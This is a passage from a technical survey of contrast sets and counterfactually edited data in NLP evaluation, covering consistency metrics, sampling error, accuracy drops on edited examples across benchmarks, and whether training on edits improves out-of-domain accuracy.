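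BERT's consistency is at the floor, so hardly any pair contains two errors. With only two labels, two errors would mean that the classifier told the reviews apart but swapped their labels. Nearly all of BERT's failures are single errors, which means it gave both reviews the same label. In about 16 of every 100 pairs, it labelled the original correctly but gave the edited version the same label, which was now wrong. In another 6, it mislabelled the original and gave the edited version the same label, which was correct there.

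However, 77.8% is slightly below the floor, which is impossible if all three figures describe the same reviews. Filling in the four possible outcomes shows the problem:

| Share of pairs (%) | Edit right | Edit wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original right | 77.8 | 16.0 | 93.8 |
| Original wrong | 6.4 | −0.2 | 6.2 |
| Total | 84.2 | 15.8 | 100 |

Rounding three figures to one decimal place could account for a gap of at most 0.15 points. More likely, the 93.8% comes from a different set of originals. Gardner and colleagues took their 488 pivots from the test portion of the reviews that the crowd workers had revised, but they describe the 93.8% only as accuracy on "the original test set", which could be larger. Kaushik and colleagues, whose BERT setup Gardner's team reused, got 93.2% on those 488 originals after training on 19,000 reviews. Using 93.2% instead changes the impossible cell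 to 0.4%, or two pairs. The interpretation of the errors would change only if the pivots were much harder for BERT than the originals used for the 93.8%.

It is also not very surprising that consistency is at the floor, since a classifier this accurate has few chances to get both members of a pair wrong. If errors on originals and edits were independent, consistency would be 0.938 × 0.842, or 79.0%, and only about five pairs would contain two errors. For IMDb, the consistency score therefore adds little to the two accuracies.

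Consistency adds more information when accuracy is low. Johnson and Marasović propose relative consistency, which compares a model with chance at the same accuracy. They treat every way of distributing the model's correct answers over the examples as equally likely, and calculate how often the resulting consistency would be no higher than the model's own. They applied this to two of Gardner and colleagues' other datasets. A grammatical parser and a model that answered questions about cause and effect had similar consistency, at 17.3% and 17.6%, but the parser's average accuracy was 55.3% and the other model's was only 40.1%. Relative consistency was close to zero for the parser and 97.8% for the question-answering model. The parser preferred one attachment and seldom changed it when the phrase changed, whereas the other model's correct answers tended to come in pairs.

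Johnson and Marasović acknowledge that their calculation assumes all examples are equally difficult. If some pairs are easier than others, correct answers will cluster in those pairs, and relative consistency will be high even if the model has no special sensitivity to the edits.

### Sets of different sizes

Each additional edit is another example the classifier can get wrong. If a classifier is right 90% of the time and its errors are independent, its consistency would be 81% on pairs and 53% on sets of six. The lowest possible consistency also falls. For sets with k members, it is one minus the sum of the k error rates, or zero if that sum exceeds one.

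The contrast sets for BoolQ, a collection of yes-or-no Google questions, contain 339 edits in 70 sets, or about 4.8 per set. RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, scored 86.1% on the originals and 71.1% on the edits. If its errors were independent, its consistency would be about 0.861 × 0.711^4.84, or 16.5%, but its observed consistency was 59.0%, or about 41 of the 70 sets.

The errors must therefore cluster. RoBERTa got about 98 edits wrong, all in the 29 or so sets it failed, so each failed set had at least 3.4 wrong edits on average. Uneven set sizes would raise the figure expected from independent errors, but it would reach 59% only if all but about three of the sets contained just one edit.

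One possible cause is that the model gives the same answer after the question is edited. The answer to "Did Deion Sanders ever win a world series?" is no, but the edited question asks whether he ever played in one, and he did. If every edit in a set reverses the answer like this, a model that always answers no will get the original right and every edit wrong. Another possibility is that some of the source paragraphs are hard to understand, so the model does poorly on any question about them. The published totals fit both explanations.

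Results on CondaQA, a set of questions about passages containing a negation, show how set size affects one model's consistency. Each passage has three edited versions. One rewords the negation, one changes what it applies to, and one removes it. Johnson and Marasović compare results for a model that answered about two thirds of the questions correctly, however the passages were grouped. Its consistency was 58.2% when they paired originals with reworded versions, about 42% to 43% when they paired originals with either of the other versions, and 27.0% for complete sets of four.

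BoolQ's 59.0% and IMDb's 77.8% can't be ranked against each other because the first requires nearly six correct answers in a row and the second only two. Gardner and colleagues warn against comparing their datasets directly, since the models and the design of the edits also differ. Johnson and Marasović recommend splitting larger sets into pairs in which only one member has the feature of interest, which would remove the difference in set size.

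### Sampling error

A different random draw of pivots would give a somewhat different score. For a consistency of c measured on n sets, the usual 95% margin is 1.96 × √(c(1 − c)/n), which is ±3.7 points for the 488 IMDb sets and ±11.5 points for the 70 BoolQ sets. BoolQ's consistency could therefore plausibly be anywhere from 47.5% to 70.5%, and a second model would have to score much higher or lower on it before the difference could be distinguished from chance.

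The formula relies on an approximation that works best with large samples, and *Position* (2025), a paper on the statistics of language model tests, advises against using the formula with fewer than a few hundred data points. For BoolQ, the approximation makes little difference. The Wilson interval, a standard alternative for small samples, runs from about 47% to 69%.

In this formula, n must be the number of sets, because a set gets only one score however many edits it contains. For accuracy on edits, the margin should account for edits being grouped into sets. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends clustered standard errors for related groups of questions, which widen the margin according to how strongly the answers within a group are correlated. The margin on RoBERTa's 71.1% accuracy on 339 BoolQ edits would be 4.8 points if its answers were independent, and at least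 10.6 points if it got each set either all right or all wrong. Its errors cluster strongly, so the true margin is probably closer to 10.6 points.

Zhuang and colleagues resample instead of using the formula. They repeatedly draw whole contrast groups at random from their data, recalculate the score each time, and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. With 3,354 groups, the range for Perplexity Decider was 68.7% to 71.5%.

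All of these margins account only for sampling error and would not show whether the editors had chosen unusually easy edits or mislabelled some of them.

### Why a good score proves less than a bad one

If a classifier gets even one correctly labelled edit wrong, it has the boundary wrong somewhere near that pivot. Getting every edit right doesn't prove that the boundary is right everywhere nearby, because editors can write only a few of the possible changes. Gardner and colleagues write that contrast sets have "solely negative predictive power", and that ordinary test sets and challenge sets have the same limitation.

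For the same reason, consistency is an upper bound on the quantity of interest, the share of pivots around which the classifier labels every nearby text correctly. A classifier that labels every text near a pivot correctly must also pass the contrast set, since C(x) is part of B(x), but it can pass the contrast set and still fail on an edit that nobody wrote. BERT's consistency of 77.8% on IMDb means that it labels every nearby text correctly for at most 77.8% of these reviews. The true share could be far lower, because each review has only one edit. Adding edits to a set can lower its score but never raise it, so larger sets give a tighter bound. High consistency on sets of six is therefore stronger evidence than the same figure on pairs.

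The bound holds only if the labels are right, since a correct classifier fails when a label is wrong. Some reviews are also hard for people to judge. Gardner and colleagues themselves had accuracies of 94.3% and 93.9% on IMDb. If both figures refer to the same pairs, their consistency was between 88.2% and 93.9%. The sample may have been as small as 100 pairs, but that range is a fairer comparison for BERT's 77.8% than a perfect score.

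## How far accuracy falls on contrast sets

Gardner and colleagues tested one model on each of their ten contrast sets, and every model scored lower on the edited examples than on the originals, by 4.6 to 25.7 points. Larger models have since closed most of this gap on film reviews, but less of it on entailment and reading comprehension.

### The ten datasets

For each dataset, Gardner and colleagues chose a model at or near the best available in 2020. They trained it on the ordinary training examples, then scored it on the original test set and on the edited examples.

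| Dataset | Task | Originals | Edits | Fall | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PERSPECTRUM | Is an argument for or against a claim? | 90.3 | 85.7 | 4.6 | 78.8 |
| IMDb | Is a film review positive or negative? | 93.8 | 84.2 | 9.6 | 77.8 |
| MATRES | Which of two events happened first? | 73.2 | 63.3 | 9.9 | 40.6 |
| BoolQ | Yes-or-no questions about a paragraph | 86.1 | 71.1 | 15.0 | 59.0 |
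| NLVR2 | Is a sentence true of two photographs? | 76.4 | 61.1 | 15.3 | 30.1 |
| Quoref | Questions that depend on whom a pronoun refers to | 70.5 | 55.4 | 15.1 | 29.9 |
| ROPES | Questions about cause and effect | 47.7 | 32.5 | 15.2 | 17.6 |
| English parsing | What does a prepositional phrase modify? | 64.7 | 46.0 | 18.7 | 17.3 |
| MC-TACO | Which times and durations are plausible? | 38.0 | 14.0 | 24.0 | 8.0 |
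| DROP | Questions that need counting, sorting or arithmetic | 79.9 | 54.2 | 25.7 | 39.0 |

The first five datasets are scored by accuracy, and the other five by measures suited to their tasks. Quoref and DROP, for example, use F1, which gives partial credit when an answer partly overlaps with the correct one.

Accuracy fell least on PERSPECTRUM. In one of its contrast sets, the editor changed the claim "Should uniforms be worn at school" to "Should uniforms be banned at school", so that an argument against uniforms now supports the claim. RoBERTa labelled 85.7% of the edits correctly. With only 217 edits, the 95% margin on that score is ±4.7 points, so the whole fall could be due to chance. The fall of 9.6 points on IMDb is well outside its margin of ±3.2. Gardner and colleagues take the high consistency on both datasets as a sign that models already handled the phenomena in them fairly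 well.

Accuracy falls more on BoolQ, but its edits belong to only 70 sets, so the true fall could be between about 4 and 26 points.

For MATRES, the editors recorded what each edit changed. The model was right on 66.5% of the edits that changed the order in which the text mentions the events, 61.8% of those that changed a verb's tense, and 60.0% of those that changed a linking word such as "once". Gardner and colleagues conclude that the model handles changes in order better than changes in linking words. But only about 96 edits changed a linking word, and a 6.5-point gap between groups this small could easily be chance. Also, changing the order in which a text mentions events does not always change the order in which they happened. "Once Colonel Collins was picked as a NASA astronaut, she followed a normal progression" describes the same sequence as the original sentence, which mentioned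 the progression first.

### Whether people find the edits harder

Models might do worse on edited examples simply because these are harder or less clear than the originals. To check this, Gardner and colleagues tested themselves on originals and edits from four of the datasets:

| Dataset | People on originals | People on edits | People's fall | Model's fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | 94.3 | 93.9 | 0.4 | 9.6 |
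| PERSPECTRUM | 91.5 | 90.3 | 1.2 | 4.6 |
| ROPES | 76.0 | 73.0 | 3.0 | 15.2 |
| Quoref | 95.2 | 88.4 | 6.8 | 15.1 |

On IMDb, people did about equally well on both versions while BERT lost almost ten points, which is convincing evidence that the edited examples aren't simply harder. The Quoref evidence is weaker, because people lost nearly half as much as the model. Some of the Quoref edits do seem to make the examples harder. For instance, the editors turned questions about a person's name into questions about the name of that person's father, and replaced some names in the text with less common ones.

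The researchers who took the test knew the tasks well, so they may have coped with extra difficulty that would trouble other readers. They did not take it for the other six datasets, which include BoolQ, MATRES and the two with the largest falls, MC-TACO and DROP.

On DROP, the model's scores fit reliance on a shortcut better than they fit extra difficulty in the edited questions. Editors added reasoning steps to some questions, which should make them harder, and changed the order of events in others. In a sample of 100 edits, the model scored 67.5 on the questions with added steps but only 47.3 on those with a changed order. In the original dataset, questions about which event came first usually follow the order of the paragraph, so a model can often answer them without comparing dates. Only 25 of the sampled edits changed the order, so this evidence is limited.

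The parser's low consistency of 17.3% reflects the difficulty of the chosen sentences as well as the edits. Gardner and colleagues deliberately chose sentences with ambiguous phrases. Even before any editing, the parser correctly attached only 64.7% of the chosen prepositional phrases, compared with about 79% of all prepositional phrases in the original data.

### Crowdsourced edits of film reviews

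Kaushik and colleagues ran similar tests on their crowd workers' revisions of IMDb reviews. They compared five types of classifier. The simplest two, a support vector machine and naive Bayes, are linear models, which give each word a weight and add up the weights. The other three are neural networks. Kaushik and colleagues trained each classifier on about 1,700 original reviews and again on about 19,000, and tested it on 488 originals and their revised versions:

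| Classifier | 1,700 reviews: originals | 1,700 reviews: revised | 19,000 reviews: originals | 19,000 reviews: revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 80.0 | 51.0 | 87.8 | 60.9 |
| Naive Bayes | 74.9 | 47.3 | 84.3 | 42.8 |
| Bi-LSTM | 79.3 | 55.7 | 86.3 | 68.0 |
| ELMo with LSTM | 81.9 | 66.7 | 86.5 | 64.3 |
| BERT | 87.4 | 82.2 | 93.2 | 88.3 |

The support vector machine evidently responded to many of the edits, even though its accuracy fell from 80% on the original reviews to 51% on the revised ones. Kaushik and colleagues describe this as a fall to guessing. But each revised review has the opposite label to its original, so a classifier whose predictions never changed would get a revision right only when it had got the original wrong. For the support vector machine, that would mean 20% accuracy. It still got many revisions wrong because the unchanged words in them outweighed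 the changed ones.

Those unchanged words help predict the label. Kaushik and colleagues deleted the edited passages from the training reviews, which left text that would suit either label, and trained the classifiers on what remained. On ordinary reviews, the two linear models got 57.8% and 59.1% right, and the Bi-LSTM got 60.2%. BERT was at chance, with 49.2%.

BERT also lost much less accuracy on the revised reviews than the other classifiers. Kaushik and colleagues suggest that pretraining helped by exposing BERT to a lot of text in which IMDb's accidental patterns may not hold. Training it on eleven times as many reviews raised its accuracy on both the original and revised reviews, but only narrowed the gap between them from 5.2 points to 4.9.

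Experts seem to write somewhat harder edits than crowd workers. With the same BERT setup, accuracy was 84.2% on the experts' edits and 88.3% on the crowd workers' edits of the same reviews. Sampling error alone could produce a difference of about this size (4.1 points).

### Crowdsourced edits of sentence pairs

BERT lost far more accuracy on entailment. After training on all of SNLI, it labelled 90.4% of the original pairs correctly, but only 74.3% of the pairs with a revised hypothesis and 54.3% of those with a revised premise. When Kaushik and colleagues trained it on 1,670 pairs, the three scores were 72.2%, 59.5% and 39.7%. Training on three hundred times as much data raised every score by 15 to 18 points but did not narrow the gaps between the original and revised pairs.

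The difference between the two types of revision suggests that the classifier relies on artifacts. Revising only the premise leaves words associated with the old label in the hypothesis, and these words mislead the classifier.

The effect is most extreme for the hypothesis-only network, which scores 15.4% on the revised premises, less than half of what guessing would achieve. It scores this low because Kaushik and colleagues paired each hypothesis with two new premises, so that the correct labels are the two that the hypothesis did not have originally. If the original premise entailed the hypothesis, for example, one new premise contradicts it and the other neither entails nor contradicts it.

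Since the network sees only the hypothesis, it must give the same answer both times. If it answers with the original label, it gets both revised pairs wrong. If it answers with either of the other two labels, it gets exactly one of them right. A hypothesis-only classifier that labels a share a of the originals correctly will therefore have an accuracy on the revised premises of

(1 − a) / 2.

For a = 0.690, the network's accuracy on the originals, the formula gives 15.5%, almost exactly the observed score. A version trained on fewer pairs scored 60.2% on the originals, for which the formula gives 19.9%, and it scored 20.5% on the revised pairs. A classifier that guesses at random gets a third of both the originals and the revised pairs right. The more a hypothesis-only classifier has learned from artifacts, the further its accuracy on the revised pairs falls below a third.

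BERT's 54.3% is not as bad as it first looks. If BERT had relied on hypotheses alone, its 90.4% on the originals would imply, by the same formula, only 4.8% on the revised premises, so it must have used the premise in a large share of the pairs. Some of its remaining errors may also come from doubtful labels, such as the one for the man who is no longer standing in front of a grill. Kaushik and colleagues did not measure how accurately people label the finished test.

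### Larger models on the same tests

In *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness* (2023), Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues asked whether larger models had solved these problems. They fine-tuned 19 models, with 60 million to 13 billion parameters, on standard datasets. For each difficult test, they reported the best score among the models that reached at least 85% on their in-distribution test.

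For film reviews, the drop in accuracy had almost disappeared. The best classifier labelled 95.7% of the experts' IMDb edits correctly, 0.3 points below its in-distribution accuracy and slightly above the 93.9% that Gardner and colleagues had themselves scored. The best score on the unedited reviews, 99.6%, is probably inflated, so the gap of about four points between the two scores probably overstates the effect of the edits. Kaushik and colleagues had taken these reviews from the half of IMDb meant for training, so any classifier fine-tuned on that full half would have seen them with their labels.

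Entailment and reading comprehension remained harder. The best score on the revised SNLI data was 82.9%, 9.2 points below the same model's in-distribution accuracy. The most comparable figure for BERT is 64.3%, its accuracy on both types of revision together, so larger models had closed much of the gap but not all of it. The best score on the BoolQ contrast sets was 79.3%, compared with RoBERTa's 71.1% three years earlier, but it was still 9.9 points below in-distribution accuracy. There are only 70 of these sets, so the improvement is uncertain. Choosing the best of many models separately for each test also inflates these best scores somewhat.

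Training data may matter as much as model size. Gupta and colleagues trained T5-11B, one of their largest models, on WANLI, an entailment dataset they consider higher in quality than SNLI. Its accuracy on the revised SNLI data held up relative to its in-distribution accuracy. However, its in-distribution accuracy was only 78.3%, which left less room for a drop.

Gupta and colleagues measured consistency with a different model, Flan-T5-11B. They gave it instructions and eight worked examples instead of fine-tuning it for each task, though its developers had already trained it on the training data of all but one of these datasets. Its scores on the original examples were much higher than its consistency, but some gap is unavoidable, so the comparison with 2020 is more informative. Consistency had risen considerably on ROPES, Quoref, MC-TACO and IMDb, but it was still low on all of them except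 IMDb. On BoolQ and DROP, scores on the original examples rose without a matching rise in consistency.

Gupta and colleagues also tried chain-of-thought prompting, in which the worked examples include explanations and the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. Chain-of-thought prompting did not improve consistency on any dataset. Sampling several chains of reasoning and taking the most common answer helped only on MC-TACO and MATRES. Two newer models, Tülu-2-13B and Llama-2-13B, were on average less consistent than Flan-T5, and Tülu-2 beat it only on PERSPECTRUM.

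### One small model, three types of edit

Researchers have since tested the same small model, ELECTRA-small (about 14 million parameters), on three automatically edited versions of SNLI. The model scores 89% to 90% on the ordinary test. On the edited versions, its accuracy fell by 6 to 17 points, depending on how the researchers made the edits.

The largest fall in accuracy, from 89.9% to 72.5%, came from edits that were not supposed to change the label. Sanwal (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Using Contrast Sets*, used a program to replace verbs, adjectives and adverbs in the hypotheses with synonyms. Despite the paper's title, this is a test with label-preserving edits, so a classifier that looked only for the word "sleeping" could do well whenever the program left that word alone. The substitutes were not always true synonyms. In one example, the program replaced "talks" with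 "babbles", so some of the 17-point fall may reflect odd wording or a real change in meaning.

Petrov (2025), in *From Superficial Patterns to Semantic Understanding*, made label-changing edits with the grammar-based program LIT. Accuracy fell from 89.8% to 74.9%. But experts agreed with only 76% of the labels on LIT's label-changing edits, so even a perfect classifier might score little more than that. One of Petrov's own examples has a questionable label. The premise describes friends hiking up a rocky mountain trail, and the hypothesis, that some people are hiking on a forest trail, is labeled a contradiction. A mountain trail can run through a forest, so "neutral" would be more accurate.

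Accuracy fell least on the edits that Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote for *Enhancing NLP Robustness and Generalization through LLM-Generated Contrast Sets*. ELECTRA-small scored 89.0% on the ordinary test, 83.2% on these edits, and 85.0% on a second set. When turning entailment into contradiction, Gemini was told to make the contradiction obvious and unambiguous, which may have made those edits easy. In *Zero-shot LLM-guided Counterfactual Generation* (2024), classifiers fine-tuned on IMDb, SNLI and a set of news articles often scored higher on edits by GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini than on the original test, which suggests that those edits were too easy to be useful.

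### Newer models and newly written edits

The leading models of 2025 and 2026 seem to have no published results on the contrast sets of Gardner and colleagues or the revised data of Kaushik and colleagues. Both have been public for more than six years, so a model might now score well only because it saw the answers during training. Researchers still use CondaQA, the set of edited passages about negation. *Making Language Models Robust Against Negation* (2025) and *Not all Negation Cues are Equal* (2026) both report models' consistency on it as well as their accuracy. Most of the other recent evidence comes from newly written edits, often for tasks that only resemble sentiment or entailment classification.

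*Reasoning Beyond Labels* (2025) studies sentiment in texts from a setting with little labelled data. GPT-4 rewrote the texts to reverse their sentiment. GPT-4-Turbo scored 0.96 out of 1 on the originals and 0.98 on the rewritten texts, while mid-sized and open models did much worse on the rewritten texts than on the originals. The GPT-4-Turbo result is hard to interpret because GPT-4, a closely related model, wrote the new versions. Human annotators also judged many of the rewritten texts incorrect or unnatural.

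Fact-checking is closer to entailment, since a model has to decide whether evidence supports a claim. In *NumPert*, Aarnes and Setty (2025) made true claims false by changing their numbers, and checked the edits by hand. In their example, a company's revenue of 5,000,000 dollars becomes fifty million. Given only instructions, GPT-4o-mini correctly labelled 85.4% of the original true claims but only 56.8% of those with a wrong number written out in words. GPT-5's accuracy rose from 76.2% on the originals to 86.4% on the same edits.

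GPT-5 may have scored higher on the edited claims because it seems to tend to answer "false", rather than because they were easier. All the originals in this comparison are true and all the edits are false, so this tendency would lower its score on the originals and raise it on the edits. When Aarnes and Setty reworded the numbers in true claims without making the claims false, GPT-5 still mislabelled about a quarter of them. Its consistency on pairs of originals and edits could therefore not be much above 76%, however well it did on the edits.

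Every model that Aarnes and Setty report did much worse on two types of edit than on the original claims. GPT-5 scored 33.3% when a percentage became negative and 19.7% when hash signs replaced the digits, though the first type had only 51 claims. Aarnes and Setty count a claim with hidden digits as false. This label is debatable, because nobody can tell whether such a claim is true, and the models often treated the hash signs as a placeholder for the correct number.

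In *Small Edits, Big Consequences*, Ismailov and Asanova (2025) ran a comparable test on programming, a task without labels. They took 50 programming problems and had a language model swap decisive words, such as "max" for "min". Six models from 2025 then wrote code for the edited problems. If the code still passed the tests for the original problem, the model had ignored the edit. The models responded to the edits in 54% of cases when the function kept its original name, and in 66% when it had a neutral name. A name that describes the old task thus had a similar effect to an artifact in SNLI, though a prompt whose function name and description disagree is also ambiguous. The real response rates are probably lower, because the models also failed about 8% to 15% of the unedited problems. Models designed to reason before answering did no better than the others.

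Reasoning did help one of the two models in a more recent test. *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) uses 350 families of questions, each with a base question and several reformulations. Some reformulations, such as a double negation, keep the answer the same, while flipping a negation reverses it, so each family combines a contrast set with label-preserving edits. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini both answered 98.9% of the base questions correctly, but GPT-5.4 was consistent on only 86.6% of the families and GPT-5.4-mini on only 60.3%. Turning on reasoning raised GPT-5.4-mini to 85.4% and left GPT-5.4 at 86.6%. Most of GPT-5.4's failures with reasoning involved quantifiers such as "all" and "some". Without those questions, its consistency was 97.7%.

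## Training on edited examples and accuracy in new domains

If contrast sets and out-of-domain tests measure the same weakness, a training method that corrects it should raise scores on both. The most studied such method is training on examples edited to change their labels. It has clearly raised accuracy on further edits by the same crowd workers, but its effects in new domains range from large gains to small losses.

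### Why edits might help

When Kaushik and colleagues trained a linear classifier on IMDb reviews, it learned to treat "horror" and "script" as signs of a negative review and "romantic" and "especially" as signs of a positive one. None of these words expresses an opinion. Workers who edited the reviews to reverse their sentiment left such words in place, so "horror" occurs in negative originals and in their positive revisions. Training on the revisions alone would not help, because "horror" would then predict the opposite label. When the originals and revisions are combined, "horror" predicts neither label, and the classifier stops relying on it. Words like "excellent" and "awful" still predict the label, and they mean much the same in product reviews.

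Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining The Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, formalise this argument with a small linear model. A feature x₁, such as the opinion words, determines the label. A second feature x₂, such as the genre, has no effect on the label but shares a cause z with x₁. If a regression can measure x₁ perfectly, it gives x₂ no weight. If it measures x₁ with noise, the weight on x₂ is

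a·b·c·σ²(noise)·σ²(z) / D,

where a is the effect of x₁ on the label, b and c are the effects of the shared cause on x₁ and x₂, and D is a positive number. The words of a review contain no measurement noise, but a classifier's imperfect representation of them has a similar effect. Editing x₁ directly cuts its link to the shared cause, which amounts to setting b to zero, so x₂ loses its weight even when there is noise.

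To test this theory, they replaced parts of the training reviews with random words. Replacing the passages that workers had edited lowered a support vector machine's accuracy by about 11 points on IMDb and 28.7 points on Yelp. Replacing everything else lowered its IMDb accuracy by about 10 points but raised its Yelp accuracy by 1.5 points, as the theory predicts. BERT's results fit the theory less well. Its Yelp accuracy fell by 31.4 points without the edited passages but also fell by 13.6 points without the rest, so the unedited words must have contained something useful.

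### Results for sentiment, sexism and hate speech

Kaushik and colleagues trained BERT on 3,400 film reviews, either all originals or half originals and half revisions, and tested it on product reviews, tweets and business reviews. These test sets did not contain equal numbers of positive and negative texts, so a classifier's preference for one label could affect its score. Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues later repeated the comparison with balanced test sets:

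| Test | Originals only | With revisions | Balanced test: originals only | Balanced test: with revisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 80.0 | 85.1 | 80.0 | 83.3 |
| Twitter | 79.3 | 82.9 | 72.6 | 82.8 |
| Yelp | 85.3 | 89.4 | 84.3 | 86.6 |

All three gains remained, but those on Amazon and Yelp shrank and the one on Twitter nearly tripled, so their size depends heavily on the test set. In the first study, four other types of classifier also improved in eleven of twelve comparisons. The exception was the ELMo network, which lost 0.7 points on Amazon. Training with the revisions slightly lowered BERT's accuracy on ordinary IMDb reviews, from 90.2% to 88.5%.

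Sen, Samory and colleagues (2021), in *How Does Counterfactually Augmented Data Impact Models for Social Computing Constructs?*, found the same pattern in three tasks. In one example from their sexism data, the editor changed "Females should not commentate on sport" to "AI should not commentate on sport". They kept the amount of training data constant and measured macro F1, which averages a score over the labels so that rare labels count as much as common ones. BERT's results were:

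| Task | In-distribution: originals only | In-distribution: with edits | New domain: originals only | New domain: with edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| Sexism | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.56 | 0.66 |
| Hate speech | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.66 |

Training on the edited examples raised accuracy in every new domain and lowered it on every in-distribution test. In-distribution accuracy should fall somewhat if the classifier stops using patterns that hold only in its training source.

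For detecting sexism, the most useful edits changed a word central to the concept, such as "females", but for hate speech, a mixture of these edits and more general ones, such as adding a negation, worked better. Sen and colleagues also warn that a classifier that gives more weight to the names of groups may flag harmless posts, including people's reports of abuse they have suffered.

### Results for entailment

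The case for training on edited examples is weaker for entailment. In *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020) trained RoBERTa on three datasets: 1,700 original SNLI pairs, the same pairs plus their revisions (8,300 in total), and 8,300 unedited SNLI pairs. They tested it on MultiNLI. Adding the revisions to the 1,700 originals improved accuracy, but training on 8,300 unedited pairs worked at least as well.

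One likely reason is that edited examples repeat most of the original wording. The edited dataset contained about 42,500 distinct four-word sequences, compared with 60,200 in the unedited one. If editing a pair takes a worker as long as writing a new one, as Huang and colleagues assume from earlier research, there is no obvious reason to pay for edits as training data.

Training on revised examples did improve accuracy on other revised examples. In the earlier experiments of Kaushik and colleagues, BERT labelled 67.1% of revised pairs correctly after training on the 8,300 originals and revisions, compared with 55.4% after training on 8,300 unedited pairs. A gain of nearly 12 points on what is in effect a contrast set therefore does not necessarily improve accuracy in a new domain, although the two studies used different models.

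MultiNLI may also be a poor test of whether the edits removed artifacts, because it has many of the same artifacts as SNLI. The negative result is not settled, either. In *Unlock the Potential of Counterfactually-Augmented Data in Out-Of-Distribution Generalization*, Fan, Chen and colleagues (2023) made a similar comparison with equal amounts of data and found that both BERT and RoBERTa generally did better on MultiNLI when trained on edited data.

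### Features that editors leave alone

*An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Joshi and He, 2021) offers an explanation for the mixed results. In its example, the premise describes a lady standing next to her two children, who are eating a pizza. The hypothesis is "The two children near the lady are eating something", and the editor changes "eating" to "drinking" to produce a contradiction. The word "two" now appears under both labels, so the classifier learns to ignore it, just as it learned to ignore "horror". But changing "two" to "three" would also have produced a contradiction. Training on edited examples therefore teaches the classifier to ignore whatever the editors left unchanged, even when it can affect the label.

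Fan and colleagues call this myopia and work out when it outweighs the benefit. Suppose a linear classifier can use three groups of independent features: useful ones that editors change, useful ones that they leave alone, and misleading ones. Let e, u and r be the squared sizes of the weights that the three groups would receive in training on originals. An ideal classifier uses the first two groups and ignores the third. The similarity between its weights and those of a trained classifier, measured by the cosine of the angle between them, is

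- √((e + u) / (e + u + r)) after training on originals
- √(e / (e + u)) after training on originals and edits.

If e = 3, u = 1 and r = 1, these are √0.80 and √0.75, so the edits do slightly more harm than good. If r = 4, the first falls to √0.50 and the edits help. Fan and colleagues suggest that sentiment depends on relatively few features, most of which editors change, while entailment depends on many more. This would explain why edits work better for sentiment, though real features are not independent or so easy to separate.

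Experiments by Joshi and He support the explanation. They sorted the SNLI edits into six types, including insertions, single-word replacements and changes to a negation, and trained RoBERTa on 700 originals plus 700 edits of one type. After training on insertions, it scored 79.3% on other insertions but 67.8% on word replacements and 55.0% on changed negations. After training on the same amount of unedited SNLI data, it scored 74.9%, 75.2% and 69.3% respectively. Accuracy on MultiNLI rose when they added more types of edit while keeping the number of examples constant.

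Editors tend to repeat the same few kinds of change. The SNLI training data contains 2,760 examples of phrase replacement but only 200 of changed negation. More edits therefore add little variety, while more unedited pairs keep adding useful features. On MultiNLI, training on edited data gave better results than training on unedited SNLI only with fewer than about 2,000 examples. The effect of the full set of edits also depended on the model. BERT scored 60.2% with edited data and 59.7% with unedited data, while RoBERTa scored 70.0% with edited data and 73.8% with unedited data. RoBERTa was pretrained on more text, and Joshi and He suggest that stronger pretrained models can already learn from ordinary SNLI data most of what they would learn from the edits.

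Myopia can also affect sentiment classifiers. In Fan and colleagues' experiments, adding revisions raised RoBERTa's accuracy on Amazon from 91.5% to 94.3% and on Yelp from 93.0% to 94.9%, but lowered it on SST from 86.4% to 85.5%, even though the revisions doubled the training data. Many of the new errors involved complicated sentences. One SST sentence calls a film predictable and then, after a "but", praises its style and depth. The classifier trained on originals was 99% confident that this was positive, while the one trained with revisions leaned slightly towards negative. Editors mostly change words, so training on their edits does little to teach a classifier how a "but" affects a sentence.

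*PairCFR* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) shows why ordinary training encourages classifiers to rely on the edited words. The unedited part of a text is identical in the original and the revision, so any weight on it moves both scores in the same direction, which helps with one and hurts with the other because their labels differ. Changing the weight on the edited words separates the two more easily. The paper's method also makes the classifier compare each text with all the differently labelled texts in the same training batch, which differ from it in many more ways. It beat the other methods tested on three of four out-of-domain tests for both sentiment and entailment. Fan and colleagues added two penalties to training for the same purpose, and raised RoBERTa's average out-of-domain accuracy from 91.6% to 93.0% on sentiment and from 71.0% to 72.7% on entailment. So at least some of the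 shortfall comes from how classifiers learn from edits, rather than from the edits themselves.

### Artifacts that editing adds

Editors also have habits. SNLI hypotheses that contain "no" or "not" are usually contradictions, and Joshi and He found that including the revisions strengthened this pattern. They also found that RoBERTa correctly classified 63.3% of MultiNLI hypotheses that contain a negation but are not contradictions after training on unedited data, and 55.7% after training on edited data. Huang and colleagues found a similar drop in accuracy on the challenge set that adds "and false is not true" to every hypothesis.

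The revisions strengthened a second artifact, in which hypotheses repeating most of the premise's words tend to be entailed. Trained on either version of the data, RoBERTa scored below 10% on the HANS examples where such a hypothesis is not entailed.

### Competency problems

In *Competency Problems*, Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) propose a general standard for what counts as an artifact. They define a competency problem as a task in which no single feature, such as the presence of one word, carries information about the label. With K possible labels, p(y | xᵢ) = 1/K for every word xᵢ and every label y. They argue that language understanding tasks should meet this standard. Even "amazing" should not predict a positive review by itself, because a competent reader knows that negation or sarcasm can reverse its effect. They accept using the word as a clue when the goal is only to sort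 reviews correctly, but not when it is to test whether a machine understands them.

Datasets depart from the standard because people favour some combinations of words and labels. Suppose a collector rejects each negative review containing "amazing" with probability r. The share of "amazing" reviews that are positive will then be 1/(2 − r), which is two thirds if r is one half. Collecting more reviews in the same way doesn't change this share and only makes the bias easier to detect.

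To detect it, Gardner, Merrill and colleagues calculate

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n),

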